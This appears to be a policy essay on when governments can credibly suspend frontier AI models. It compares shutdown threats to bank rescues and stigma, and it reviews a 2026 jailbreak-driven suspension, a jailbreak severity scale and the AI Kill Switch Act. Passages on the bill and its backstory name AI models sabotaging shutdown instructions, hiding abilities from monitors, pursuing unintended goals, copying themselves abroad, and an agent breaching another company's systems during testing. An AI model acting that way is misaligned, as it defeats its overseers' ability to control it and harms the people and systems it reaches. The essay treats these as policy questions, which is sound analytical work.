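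The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still lead. In an open-ended pause, it could lose that lead, possibly to a less careful developer. But the old commitment was about models that Anthropic could not control, and a rival building one too does not make such a model safer. The argument therefore works only if the rival's model would be more dangerous than Anthropic's.

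Critics attacked Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. In a statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself beyond human control "yet races to build it first". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They have a point about credibility, whether or not Anthropic's reasons were good, because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can drop when keeping it looks too burdensome.

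Less than two weeks later, Anthropic did slow down alone. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

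The delay is consistent with the February argument because it is short enough for Anthropic to stay near the front. But it doesn't replace the old commitment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this leaves the company to judge when that point has come.

### Whether restraint is a costly signal

A delay is evidence that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would not have delayed too. Suppose a delay costs a careful developer $20 million and a careless one $60 million, because the careless one has more to repair. If a reputation for safety is worth $40 million, only the careful developer will delay. If it is worth $80 million, both will, and customers learn nothing from the delay.

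OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 was a fairly weak signal by this standard, because it lasted less than five weeks and the company always intended to release the model. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, objected that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". The slowdown is still useful evidence about the credibility of OpenAI's framework, because the company followed it when doing so caused a delay.

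OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September was a stronger signal because the company gave up the launch entirely. But it had later models to sell instead, and outsiders could not tell how much money it had lost. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared it to a carmaker holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. If that comparison is right, the cancellation met a minimum standard rather than showing unusual care.

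Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the announcement caused the rise, the delay benefited shareholders, and a careless company might copy it. But a one-day rise is weak evidence, especially for shares that had been trading for less than two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have affected the price.

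Nolan also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to fake because Anthropic loses these employees' work on new models whatever investors think of the announcement.

### Slowing down together

If each developer is afraid to stop alone, they could agree to slow down together. They came close to doing so publicly on 12 September 2026, after Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, the former Trump official who had criticised Anthropic in June, dared the companies to slow down without waiting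 for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they only wanted rules that favoured them.

Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. US antitrust law generally allows rivals to reach the same decision independently, but not to agree to restrict what they sell. The case may therefore depend on whether the companies did anything beyond praising the same essay.

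Even a weak lawsuit makes a promise to slow down jointly less credible, because a company that wants to leave can say its lawyers insisted, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason. A written agreement with penalties would be more believable, but it would also give the subscribers better evidence for their lawsuit.

A law that applied to every US developer would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei has proposed one that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. A leading company may gain if everyone has to slow down, which is a reason for legislators to write the limits themselves.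 Amodei accepts that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, so a national law would not remove the fear of foreign rivals. The government would also have to be willing to enforce the law, and the size of *D* would matter again.

### Making a shutdown less disruptive

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to ban houses on the flood plain, so that the government never has to decide whether to build dams to protect them. A similar rule for AI would stop essential services from depending on a single model. Without such a rule, developers and customers can still prepare for a suspension so that it does less damage.

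In the invented example, disruption costs $2 per user, and the threat is no longer credible above 50 million users. The table shows what happens if a fallback, a model that takes over when the main one goes offline, prevents part of that cost.

| Disruption that the fallback prevents | Remaining cost per user | Users above which the threat fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | 50 million |
| 50% | $1.00 | 100 million |
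| 80% | $0.40 | 250 million |
| 95% | $0.10 | 1 billion |

The fallback must not have the same flaw as the model that was shut down. In Anthropic's tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one exploit from Amazon's report, so an older model from the same developer may be a poor fallback after some jailbreaks. Customers can reduce this risk with continuity plans that name a second supplier or a way of working without AI for a few days. The second supplier should not rely on the same cloud company as the first.

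Customers value a good fallback, but offering one makes a developer easier to suspend, so a developer that hopes to be indispensable may put in too little effort. Customers may also prepare too little, because each pays for its own plan while everybody benefits from a more credible threat. These are arguments for making the preparations compulsory, at least for the largest models.

A lower *D* would also lead to more false alarms, which weaken developers' reasons to be careful. With 50 million users and a fallback that prevents 80% of the disruption, the threshold for suspension falls from a 10% chance of harm to 2%, so officials would act on weaker evidence. An authority with good fallbacks therefore also needs good evidence about who is at fault.

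The Dodd-Frank Act requires large US banks to write plans, often called living wills, for winding down if they fail. It also gave regulators new powers to make a failed bank's lenders bear its losses. An AI developer could write a similar plan for a shutdown, listing the services that depend on each model, the fallback for each service, and the customers, such as hospitals, that should keep access longest.

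There is good evidence that investors took the bank reforms seriously. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, estimated that the largest US banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional lenders after the crisis, adjusting for changes in their risk of insolvency. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the crisis implied only about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's lenders take losses. That chance rose to about 10% after the crisis and later to as much as 20%, so investors still thought a rescue was much more likely.

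Falasconi reaches a similar result by another method. The perceived chance of rescue fell to 75% with the Dodd-Frank Act, stayed there through 2013, and then recovered to about 85%. Banks' debt also fell by about 3 percentage points as a share of their assets, and Falasconi attributes half of this to lower expectations of rescue. This is evidence that a more credible threat to let firms fail makes them more cautious, even when they still expect to be rescued most of the time.

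None of these studies isolates the effect of the wind-down plans, because the plans were introduced alongside the new powers and stricter capital rules. The reforms also haven't faced their most important test, which is whether governments will have the resolve to impose losses when the next very important bank is close to failure. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* calls this an open question. One reason for doubt is that US regulators protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, a much smaller bank, in 2023.

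AI developers can test their plans more easily than banks can. A bank that rehearsed its failure in public might start a run, but a developer can switch some of its customers to the fallback for an hour and count what breaks. If little breaks, officials will know that *D* is small, and the developer will be aware that officials know this.

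## Constructive ambiguity: whether to say in advance what triggers a shutdown

A developer can be sure that officials would carry out a shutdown without knowing what would trigger one. After June 2026, nobody outside the US government could say with confidence what a developer should do to avoid an order like Anthropic's. Some central bankers would see this uncertainty as an advantage. They have long kept quiet about which banks they would rescue, on the theory that a bank that can't count on help will take fewer risks.

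### Why a central bank might help only some banks

The phrase "constructive ambiguity" comes from diplomacy. Central bankers usually trace its use in their field to Gerald Corrigan, who used it in 1990 as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economist Xavier Freixas formalized the idea in 1999 by comparing what a rescue costs the public with what a bank's closure costs. He found that a central bank may do best to rescue only some of the banks that qualify for help, but that it should always rescue a bank whose closure would do enough damage.

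Some invented numbers show why rescuing only some banks can make sense. Suppose a careless bank has a 50% chance of failing and a careful one has a 10% chance. Carelessness earns the owners an extra 12. Closure costs them 50, and a rescue costs them nothing. For the public, a closure costs 100 and a rescue costs 30. If the central bank rescues a share *p* of failing banks, carelessness adds this much to the owners' expected loss:

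$$(0.5 - 0.1)(1-p)\times 50 = 20\,(1-p)$$

Banks gain nothing by being careless as long as this is at least 12, so the central bank can rescue up to 40% of failing banks without making any of them careless.

| Share of failing banks rescued | How banks behave | Expected public cost per bank |
|---|---|---|
| None | Carefully | 10 |
| 40% | Carefully | 7.2 |
| All | Carelessly | 15 |

The central bank in this example doesn't need secrecy, since it could announce the 40% and choose banks by lottery. But once a bank has failed, a rescue costs 70 less than a closure, so officials would be tempted to rescue it whatever the lottery result. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. By staying vague, the central bank avoids promising a lottery it probably wouldn't respect, but banks can see the same temptation and may expect a rescue anyway.

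One standard objection to constructive ambiguity is that it fails if everyone expects a rescue. Investors came to expect more rescues after Lehman Brothers failed, even though the government had just refused one.

Vagueness can also hide leniency. If an authority has never said when it will act, nobody can show that it should have acted and didn't. An official who leaves a dangerous model online because its developer is popular can say that the evidence was too weak to justify a shutdown.

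Ambiguity may also favour firms with good connections. In the US bank rescue of 2008, links to politicians on the House finance committees helped predict which banks won approval. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other AI models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order against Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. These facts don't show that the order was political, but a published standard would have made it easier to rule that out.

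Ambiguity also gives AI developers less guidance than it gives banks. A bank that doesn't know whether the central bank will help it still knows what to be careful about, because the losses it would bear without help mostly follow from its own risks. A shutdown is a penalty that depends on what officials think of the developer, so if they are vague about what would trigger one, the developer doesn't know what to change.

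### What a threat has to do to deter carelessness

Suppose a developer gains 20 by skipping a safeguard and loses 50 if it is suspended. If only developers that skip the safeguard are ever suspended, a 40% chance of suspension is just enough to deter them, since 40% of 50 is 20.

But officials make mistakes, and they may also suspend a careful developer. If careless developers face a 50% chance and careful ones a 30% chance, skipping the safeguard raises the chance of suspension by only 20 percentage points. The expected penalty for carelessness is then 10, which is less than the 20 it gains, so deterrence fails even though half of all careless developers lose their models. In general, a threat deters only if

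$$(p_{\text{careless}} - p_{\text{careful}}) \times \text{cost of suspension} \;\ge\; \text{gain from carelessness}$$

| Chance of suspension if careless | Chance if careful | Expected penalty for carelessness | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20 | Just |
| 50% | 10% | 20 | Just |
| 50% | 30% | 10 | No |
| 70% | 30% | 20 | Just |
| 90% | 80% | 5 | No |

The authority in the bottom row is the harshest in the table, but it deters least. Developers under it expect to lose their models whatever they do, so they may as well take the 20.

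An authority could compensate for poorly targeted suspensions with a heavier penalty. In the third row, doubling the cost of suspension to 100 would restore deterrence. But it would also double a careful developer's expected loss from 15 to 30, and some careful developers might leave the market.

Developers' incentive to be careful depends on how much they believe carelessness raises their odds of a shutdown. Officials may have a consistent private standard that makes a shutdown much more likely for careless developers, but developers can't act on that standard if they don't know what it is.

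### When uncertainty about the line helps

The case for vagueness is stronger when everyone knows what officials care about and only the exact threshold is uncertain. Suppose officials use a safety test marked out of 100, a developer's model currently scores 50, and a suspension still costs 50.

If the developer knows that the pass mark is 60, it will stop at 60. If it knows only that the mark is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 70, each extra point in that range cuts its chance of suspension by 5 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to the developer. If each point costs 2 to gain, the developer will continue to 70, making it safer than it would have been with a published pass mark.

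If a point instead costs 3, a developer facing a known pass mark of 60 still complies, because 10 points cost 30 and a suspension costs 50. If the mark is uncertain, each point is worth only 2.5, so the developer makes no improvement. Uncertainty about the pass mark therefore leads developers to take more care when care is cheap, but can lead them to take none when it is expensive. For AI, adding a test before release may be fairly cheap, while a classifier that blocks many harmless requests loses its developer customers every day.

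### China's circuit breakers

A publicly known trigger is also risky, because people may rush to act before it is reached. On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breakers from the next day.

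The finance researchers Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later modelled how such a rule can cause the fall it is meant to contain. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares don't want to be stuck with them while the market is closed, so they sell as the price nears the limit, and their selling pushes it closer. In the model, the circuit breaker makes the price more likely to reach the limit, and this effect gets stronger as the price approaches it. Economists call this a magnet effect.

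The Chinese episode fits the model but is weak evidence alone, because investors had other reasons to sell that week, such as a falling currency. The spacing of the limits probably made the selling worse. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would shut the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. US exchanges space their limits more widely, at 7%, 13% and 20%.

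In AI, the form of the rush depends on who is rushing. If officials announced a suspension for Friday, an attacker with a working jailbreak would use it as much as possible before then. A developer that expected a new testing rule in January might release its model in December. A developer that feared a suspension might hurry to sign up hospitals and banks, since a model that many people depend on is harder to take offline. A developer might also spend slightly less on training than the amount at which a law applies to its model.

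The self-fulfilling part of the magnet effect seems weaker for AI. Traders who expect a halt sell shares, which moves the price towards the limit, but a jailbreak doesn't become more powerful because customers expect a suspension. The effect could occur if the trigger were the amount of misuse, since attackers rushing to act before a suspension would bring it closer. For most triggers, the larger risk is that developers act early or stay just below the threshold.

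Both problems are smaller if the consequences rise gradually. A developer has much less reason to race against a rule whose first step is to block one function than against one that takes the whole model offline. An authority can also publish its rule but keep each alarm private until it acts. Attackers would then know that officials suspend models for a certain kind of jailbreak, but not that a suspension was due that afternoon. Ordinary users would get no warning either.

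### What other developers could learn from the June order

Commentators drew very different lessons from the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a leading model. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* described the order as a disputed safety intervention made through the wrong legal instrument, and said the ban on foreign nationals was probably a side effect of using export controls. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* said outsiders could hardly know which side was right.

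Officials cited both Anthropic's conduct and the model's power as reasons for the order, and whether it deters another developer depends on which reason that developer believes. Suppose a developer thinks that if the reason was conduct, it would face a 60% chance of suspension when careless and 10% when careful. If the reason was power, it thinks the chance would be 50% either way. The table shows the results for the earlier example, where a developer gains 20 from carelessness and loses 50 if suspended.

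| What the developer believes | Chance if careless | Chance if careful | Expected penalty for carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct was the reason | 60% | 10% | 25 |
| Power was the reason | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Either is equally likely | 55% | 30% | 12.5 |

A developer that is sure conduct was the reason for the suspension will keep the safeguard, but one that can't decide between the two explanations will skip it. In this example, officials lost half of the deterrent effect by not making their reason clear, although the suspension cost just as much.

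The settlement didn't resolve this uncertainty. Michelle Lopes Maldonado points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) that the two sides negotiated through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the action or what had satisfied the government. She calls the remaining uncertainty "a standing risk premium on frontier AI", meaning that customers will treat every leading American model as a slightly riskier purchase. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised companies to prepare for export controls on other developers' models too.

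Officials had a reason to keep the jailbreak secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers. But they could have named the kind of fault involved and the kind of fix they wanted without describing the technique.

A more serious defence of vagueness is that nobody can list every danger in advance. OpenAI's framework already had a rule for hacking abilities when one was needed for Astra, but a government that could act only on the dangers it had listed couldn't respond to a new one. This is a good argument for a reserve power to act on unlisted dangers, but it doesn't justify silence about dangers that officials already understand, such as jailbreaks, which were a familiar problem by June 2026.

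### A scale for jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models;
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks the same technique works for;
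- ease of weaponization, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets, while the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a problem in the real world.

On this scale, the Amazon jailbreak scores low for capability gain if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic classes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor ones that mostly unlock requests the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Breadth is harder to score, because officials claimed that the technique had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. With this scale, both sides would have seen in June what they were disagreeing about and which test to run, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

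The June proposal had no formula for combining the scores, and the choice of formula matters a lot. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers powerful new abilities across many tasks, but is very hard to find and use, might score 4, 4, 1 and 1. Another that is easy to find and use, but gives attackers no new abilities, might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. Both total 10, though only the first is worth worrying about. A sensible formula would give a low overall score to any jailbreak that adds no new abilities, however easy it is to use.

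The baseline for the capability criterion also changes as other models are released. If three developers release equally powerful models with a shared flaw, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what attackers can get from the other two. All three would score low, even though the danger would be greater than if only one model had the flaw. One solution would be to score the flaw across all the models that have it, by comparing what attackers could do with those models to what they could do without any of them.

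Anthropic designed the scale mainly to guide developers. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock. The scale has no score at which a government would suspend a model. An official scale would need an independent scorer, because developers would have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models low.

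Maldonado wants Congress to create a rating system like the one the security industry uses to catalogue software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators, developers and researchers. If the consequences of each rating were also published, developers would learn much more than they did from the June order.

### The federal bills

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it unclear who would use them, on what, and when. Feldgoise and colleagues note that several proposals would require developers to have a kill switch, but only some would let officials order its use. Representative Tom Kean's AI Emergency Button Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would make developers install one, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Such a requirement makes a shutdown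 faster but gives developers little information about what would trigger one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a developer to act once a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident:

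- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or could shut it down;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

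These triggers are public, but some are very broad. An AI agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish its task faster is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and so is one that tries to copy itself to another country. The bill handles this by requiring the response to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Developers would therefore know roughly which behaviour could lead to an order, but not whether the order would block one account or shut down the whole model.

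The bill's triggers are narrow in other ways, and it probably wouldn't have authorised the suspension of Fable 5 if it had been law in June. The June order concerned people misusing a model, while the bill mostly concerns models that misbehave by themselves. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing.

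The same exclusion affects the case that gave the bill its publicity. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers models that a company offers to others. Exempting testing makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a safe setting. But the exemption could end when a test reaches another company's systems, since the setting is then no longer safe.

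The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the individual model, a new model would be exempt until at least the following January, because it had no earnings the year before. If it means all of a company's large models, the leading developers are covered from the first day. The department could clarify this, since the bill requires it to update its definitions every year. Annual updates would also make it harder for developers to stay just under the thresholds.

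A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The orders would have no time limit. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and a court could easily take longer, so most companies would probably negotiate, as Anthropic did. If orders lapsed after two weeks unless the department renewed them with written reasons, officials would have to explain any longer shutdown early enough for the explanation to be useful.

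The fine for defying an order could be up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The fine alone might not persuade the largest developers to comply if a single model brings in more than that. The department could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

Other developers might learn little from an order under this bill. The bill would require the department to report its reasons to Congress but not to publish them, and it would exempt developers' nonpublic information from disclosure. Publishing a short account of each order, without technical details, would do much more to deter other developers.

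In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

Congress might also make it easier to issue another order like the one in June, but without adding any safety standard. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. If the act had been law, it would have resolved one of the main legal doubts about the order against Anthropic, but it would not have given developers any guidance on how to avoid such an order.

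### Europe, California and the White House

The EU's AI Act already contains powers to take AI off the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first open talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. Anthropic's suspension ended in a similar way, but in Europe the negotiation can come before the model goes offline. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, national authorities can order a withdrawal or recall when a system breaks the Act's rules. Under Article 82, they can also act against a system that follows every rule but still presents a risk. This kind of reserve power is suited to unforeseen dangers.

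California has moved towards a broader power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 calling for a panel of experts to develop new safety measures, as Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*. Recommendations Newsom released in November would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they deem dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A law worded that way would leave officials almost entirely free to decide what triggers a shutdown.

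| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | No published safety standard | Commerce Department | No outside approval beforehand; no court ruled | Until the department changes its letter |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary, after consultation | Reconsideration within five days of a request; appeals court | No limit |
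| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU courts | No fixed limit |
| California's recommendations | Systems that officials deem dangerous | State officials | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |

If federal and state officials both had such powers, developers would face two sets of triggers. Suppose each authority, acting independently, has a 50% chance of suspending a careless developer and a 30% chance of suspending a careful one. With both in place, the chance of at least one suspension rises to 75% for the careless developer and 51% for the careful one. The gap between them grows by only 4 percentage points, from 20 to 24, while the careful developer's risk grows by 21. A second vague authority would therefore mostly add risk that developers can't avoid by being careful.

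Lieu has asked the industry whether it wants "the federal government to do it" or 50 states. But Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a federal law that stopped states from setting stricter standards. Stricter state rules need not cause the problem above if each state publishes its triggers.

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may catch faults before they become emergencies, but these commitments don't limit when the Commerce Department can use export controls.

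### What officials can usefully keep secret

An AI authority could publish the kinds of fault that lead to a suspension but keep its particular tests secret and change them often, much as teachers announce the syllabus but not the exam questions. A developer that prepared only for known tests would then be more likely to fail, while one that had fixed the underlying faults would have little to fear. If the tests were public, developers could learn to pass them without becoming safer, just as US banks improved their official ratios while buying riskier assets.

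Maldonado's proposed procedure would make the consequences of good conduct clearer. The government would confidentially tell the developer about a jailbreak and give it a fixed time to repair and verify its safeguards. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, and would start by restricting the dangerous function or allowing only vetted users access. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. She would allow an immediate shutdown if there were a credible risk of catastrophe.

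She would also require officials to show that the dangerous ability wasn't already available from foreign models or models with public weights. This would prevent suspensions that only send users elsewhere. But it could protect a powerful model that made an existing kind of attack far cheaper, so the test should be how much the model adds to the danger.

Amodei had called for something similar in an essay published days before the June order. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

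Under a procedure like Maldonado's, the developer in the deterrence example might face a 10% chance of suspension if it repairs its model in time and an 80% chance if it refuses. The expected penalty for refusing would be 35, well above the developer's gain of 20. The hard part would be agreeing on whether a repair had worked. According to one official, government testers found Anthropic's first changes inadequate in June, so the procedure would need to specify in advance who runs the final test and what result counts as a pass.

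## Stigma and concealment: whether developers report their own problems

A repair procedure like Maldonado's can start only once officials know about a fault. The developer often knows first, and it has a reason to keep quiet if reporting the fault could take its model offline. Banks face a similar choice when they need an emergency loan. Many have paid more to borrow elsewhere because they feared what others would conclude if an emergency loan became public.

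### Why banks refuse cheap loans

The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to sound banks against collateral. Before 2003 it charged less interest than the Fed's target for market rates, so the Fed made banks show that they had already tried private lenders. Anyone who learned that a bank had borrowed there could guess that nobody else would lend to it. In 2003 the Fed raised the window's rate above its target and stopped asking sound banks why they wanted the money, but those banks still mostly avoided borrowing there.

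The Fed kept borrowers' names secret, but banks had reason to fear being identified. In August 2007 the press reported that Deutsche Bank had used the discount window. The Fed published weekly lending totals for each of its districts, which sometimes helped analysts work out who had borrowed.

Stigma can also reinforce itself. Suppose 14 banks need cash, five weak and nine sound. If all of them borrow from the central bank's discount window, a borrower there has a 36% chance of being weak. If six of the sound banks pay a little more to borrow privately, only eight banks use the window and the chance rises to 63%. The three remaining sound banks then have an even stronger reason to avoid the window.

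Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, measured banks' reluctance to borrow from the Fed's discount window. In December 2007 the Fed began to auction loans, mostly for 28 days, to the same banks that could use the window and against the same collateral. Every winner paid the lowest rate that the Fed accepted. A bank that didn't mind using the window had no reason to bid above the window's rate, because it could borrow there if a lower bid lost.

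But 56% of bids up to September 2008 were above the window's rate, by 0.44 percentage points on average and by 1.43 points in the auction after Lehman Brothers failed. Occasional mistakes can't explain this, because half of the banks that ever bid above the window's rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. Banks in the New York district, where a single borrower was harder to pick out of the weekly total, were less likely to bid above the window's rate.

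Avoiding the window added about 7.5% to the interest banks paid at the auctions. Armantier and colleagues estimate that avoiding it cost banks $3.4 billion in total, including the cost in one private market. That total is probably much too high because their formula applies yearly interest rates to loans that lasted weeks or months, a problem that doesn't affect the 7.5% figure.

### What happened when the names came out

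Northern Rock, Britain's fifth largest mortgage lender, depended on borrowing from other banks. When that lending stopped in August 2007, Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for help. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, the BBC revealed the support at 8.30 pm on 13 September, before the two sides had settled its terms. Long queues formed outside branches the next day.

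The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) reports that the bank's customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion, about a fifth of their deposits, in three days. On 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee their savings. The queues disappeared, but customers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month.

News of a loan meant to steady Northern Rock started a run on the bank. Customers had reason to withdraw their money. If the bank had gone into insolvency proceedings, they would have lost access to their savings for months, and deposit insurance at the time left small savers to bear part of any loss. The Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors' "reckless business model", but also criticised the authorities for taking days rather than hours to finalise and announce the support. The run therefore doesn't show how customers would have treated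 a healthy bank that borrowed.

The United States provides a better test. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, began making secret loans to banks in February 1932. On 22 August the clerk of the House of Representatives unexpectedly published a partial list of borrowers. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on such lists than from borrowers the lists left out. An earlier draft put the fall in the listed banks' ratio of deposits to assets at 5–7%. The 2017 version adds that the stigma faded for the first banks listed once later lists named others.

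The lists also changed which banks asked for help. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, counted applications from five states. An average of 3.45 new banks applied each day before the lists came out and 0.60 afterwards, although the lender was no more likely to turn them down. The later period lasted more than a year and included the nationwide bank closure of March 1933, so stigma may not explain the whole drop.

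Total requests fell only from 4.71 a day to 4.03 because existing borrowers kept returning. A regulator that counted only total requests would have missed the effect. The same could happen with AI if a few developers whose faults are already public keep sending reports while the others stop.

In *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) studied the Atlanta Fed's district, where some banks switched from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to the discount window because it still kept their names secret. Banks that had appeared on a list were 52% more likely to keep borrowing from the RFC, perhaps because they had less left to hide.

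The stigma of an intervention can outlast it. In March 1933 the US government closed all banks and let them reopen in stages. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. If AI customers react similarly, a suspension of a few weeks could cost a developer far more than a few weeks of sales, which would give it a stronger reason to hide a fault.

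### Lending to many banks at once

The Fed designed its auctions to make borrowing look ordinary. No bank could take more than 10% of the money on offer, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners. Bidding set the interest rate, and winners received the money three days later, so outsiders had less reason to think a bidder was desperate.

Banks used the auctions heavily from the start. They avoided the window even though it had the same borrowing requirements, as Hu and Zhang (2018) point out in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*. It is less clear whether the auctions achieved their wider aim of making it cheaper for banks to borrow from each other. Taylor and Williams (2008), in *A Black Swan in the Money Market*, found no evidence that they did. McAndrews, Sarkar and Wang (2011), in *Did the Fed's Term Auction Facility Work?*, linked the auctions to a fall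 in the part of borrowing costs that reflects a shortage of cash, and attributed the disagreement to errors in how studies had set up their tests.

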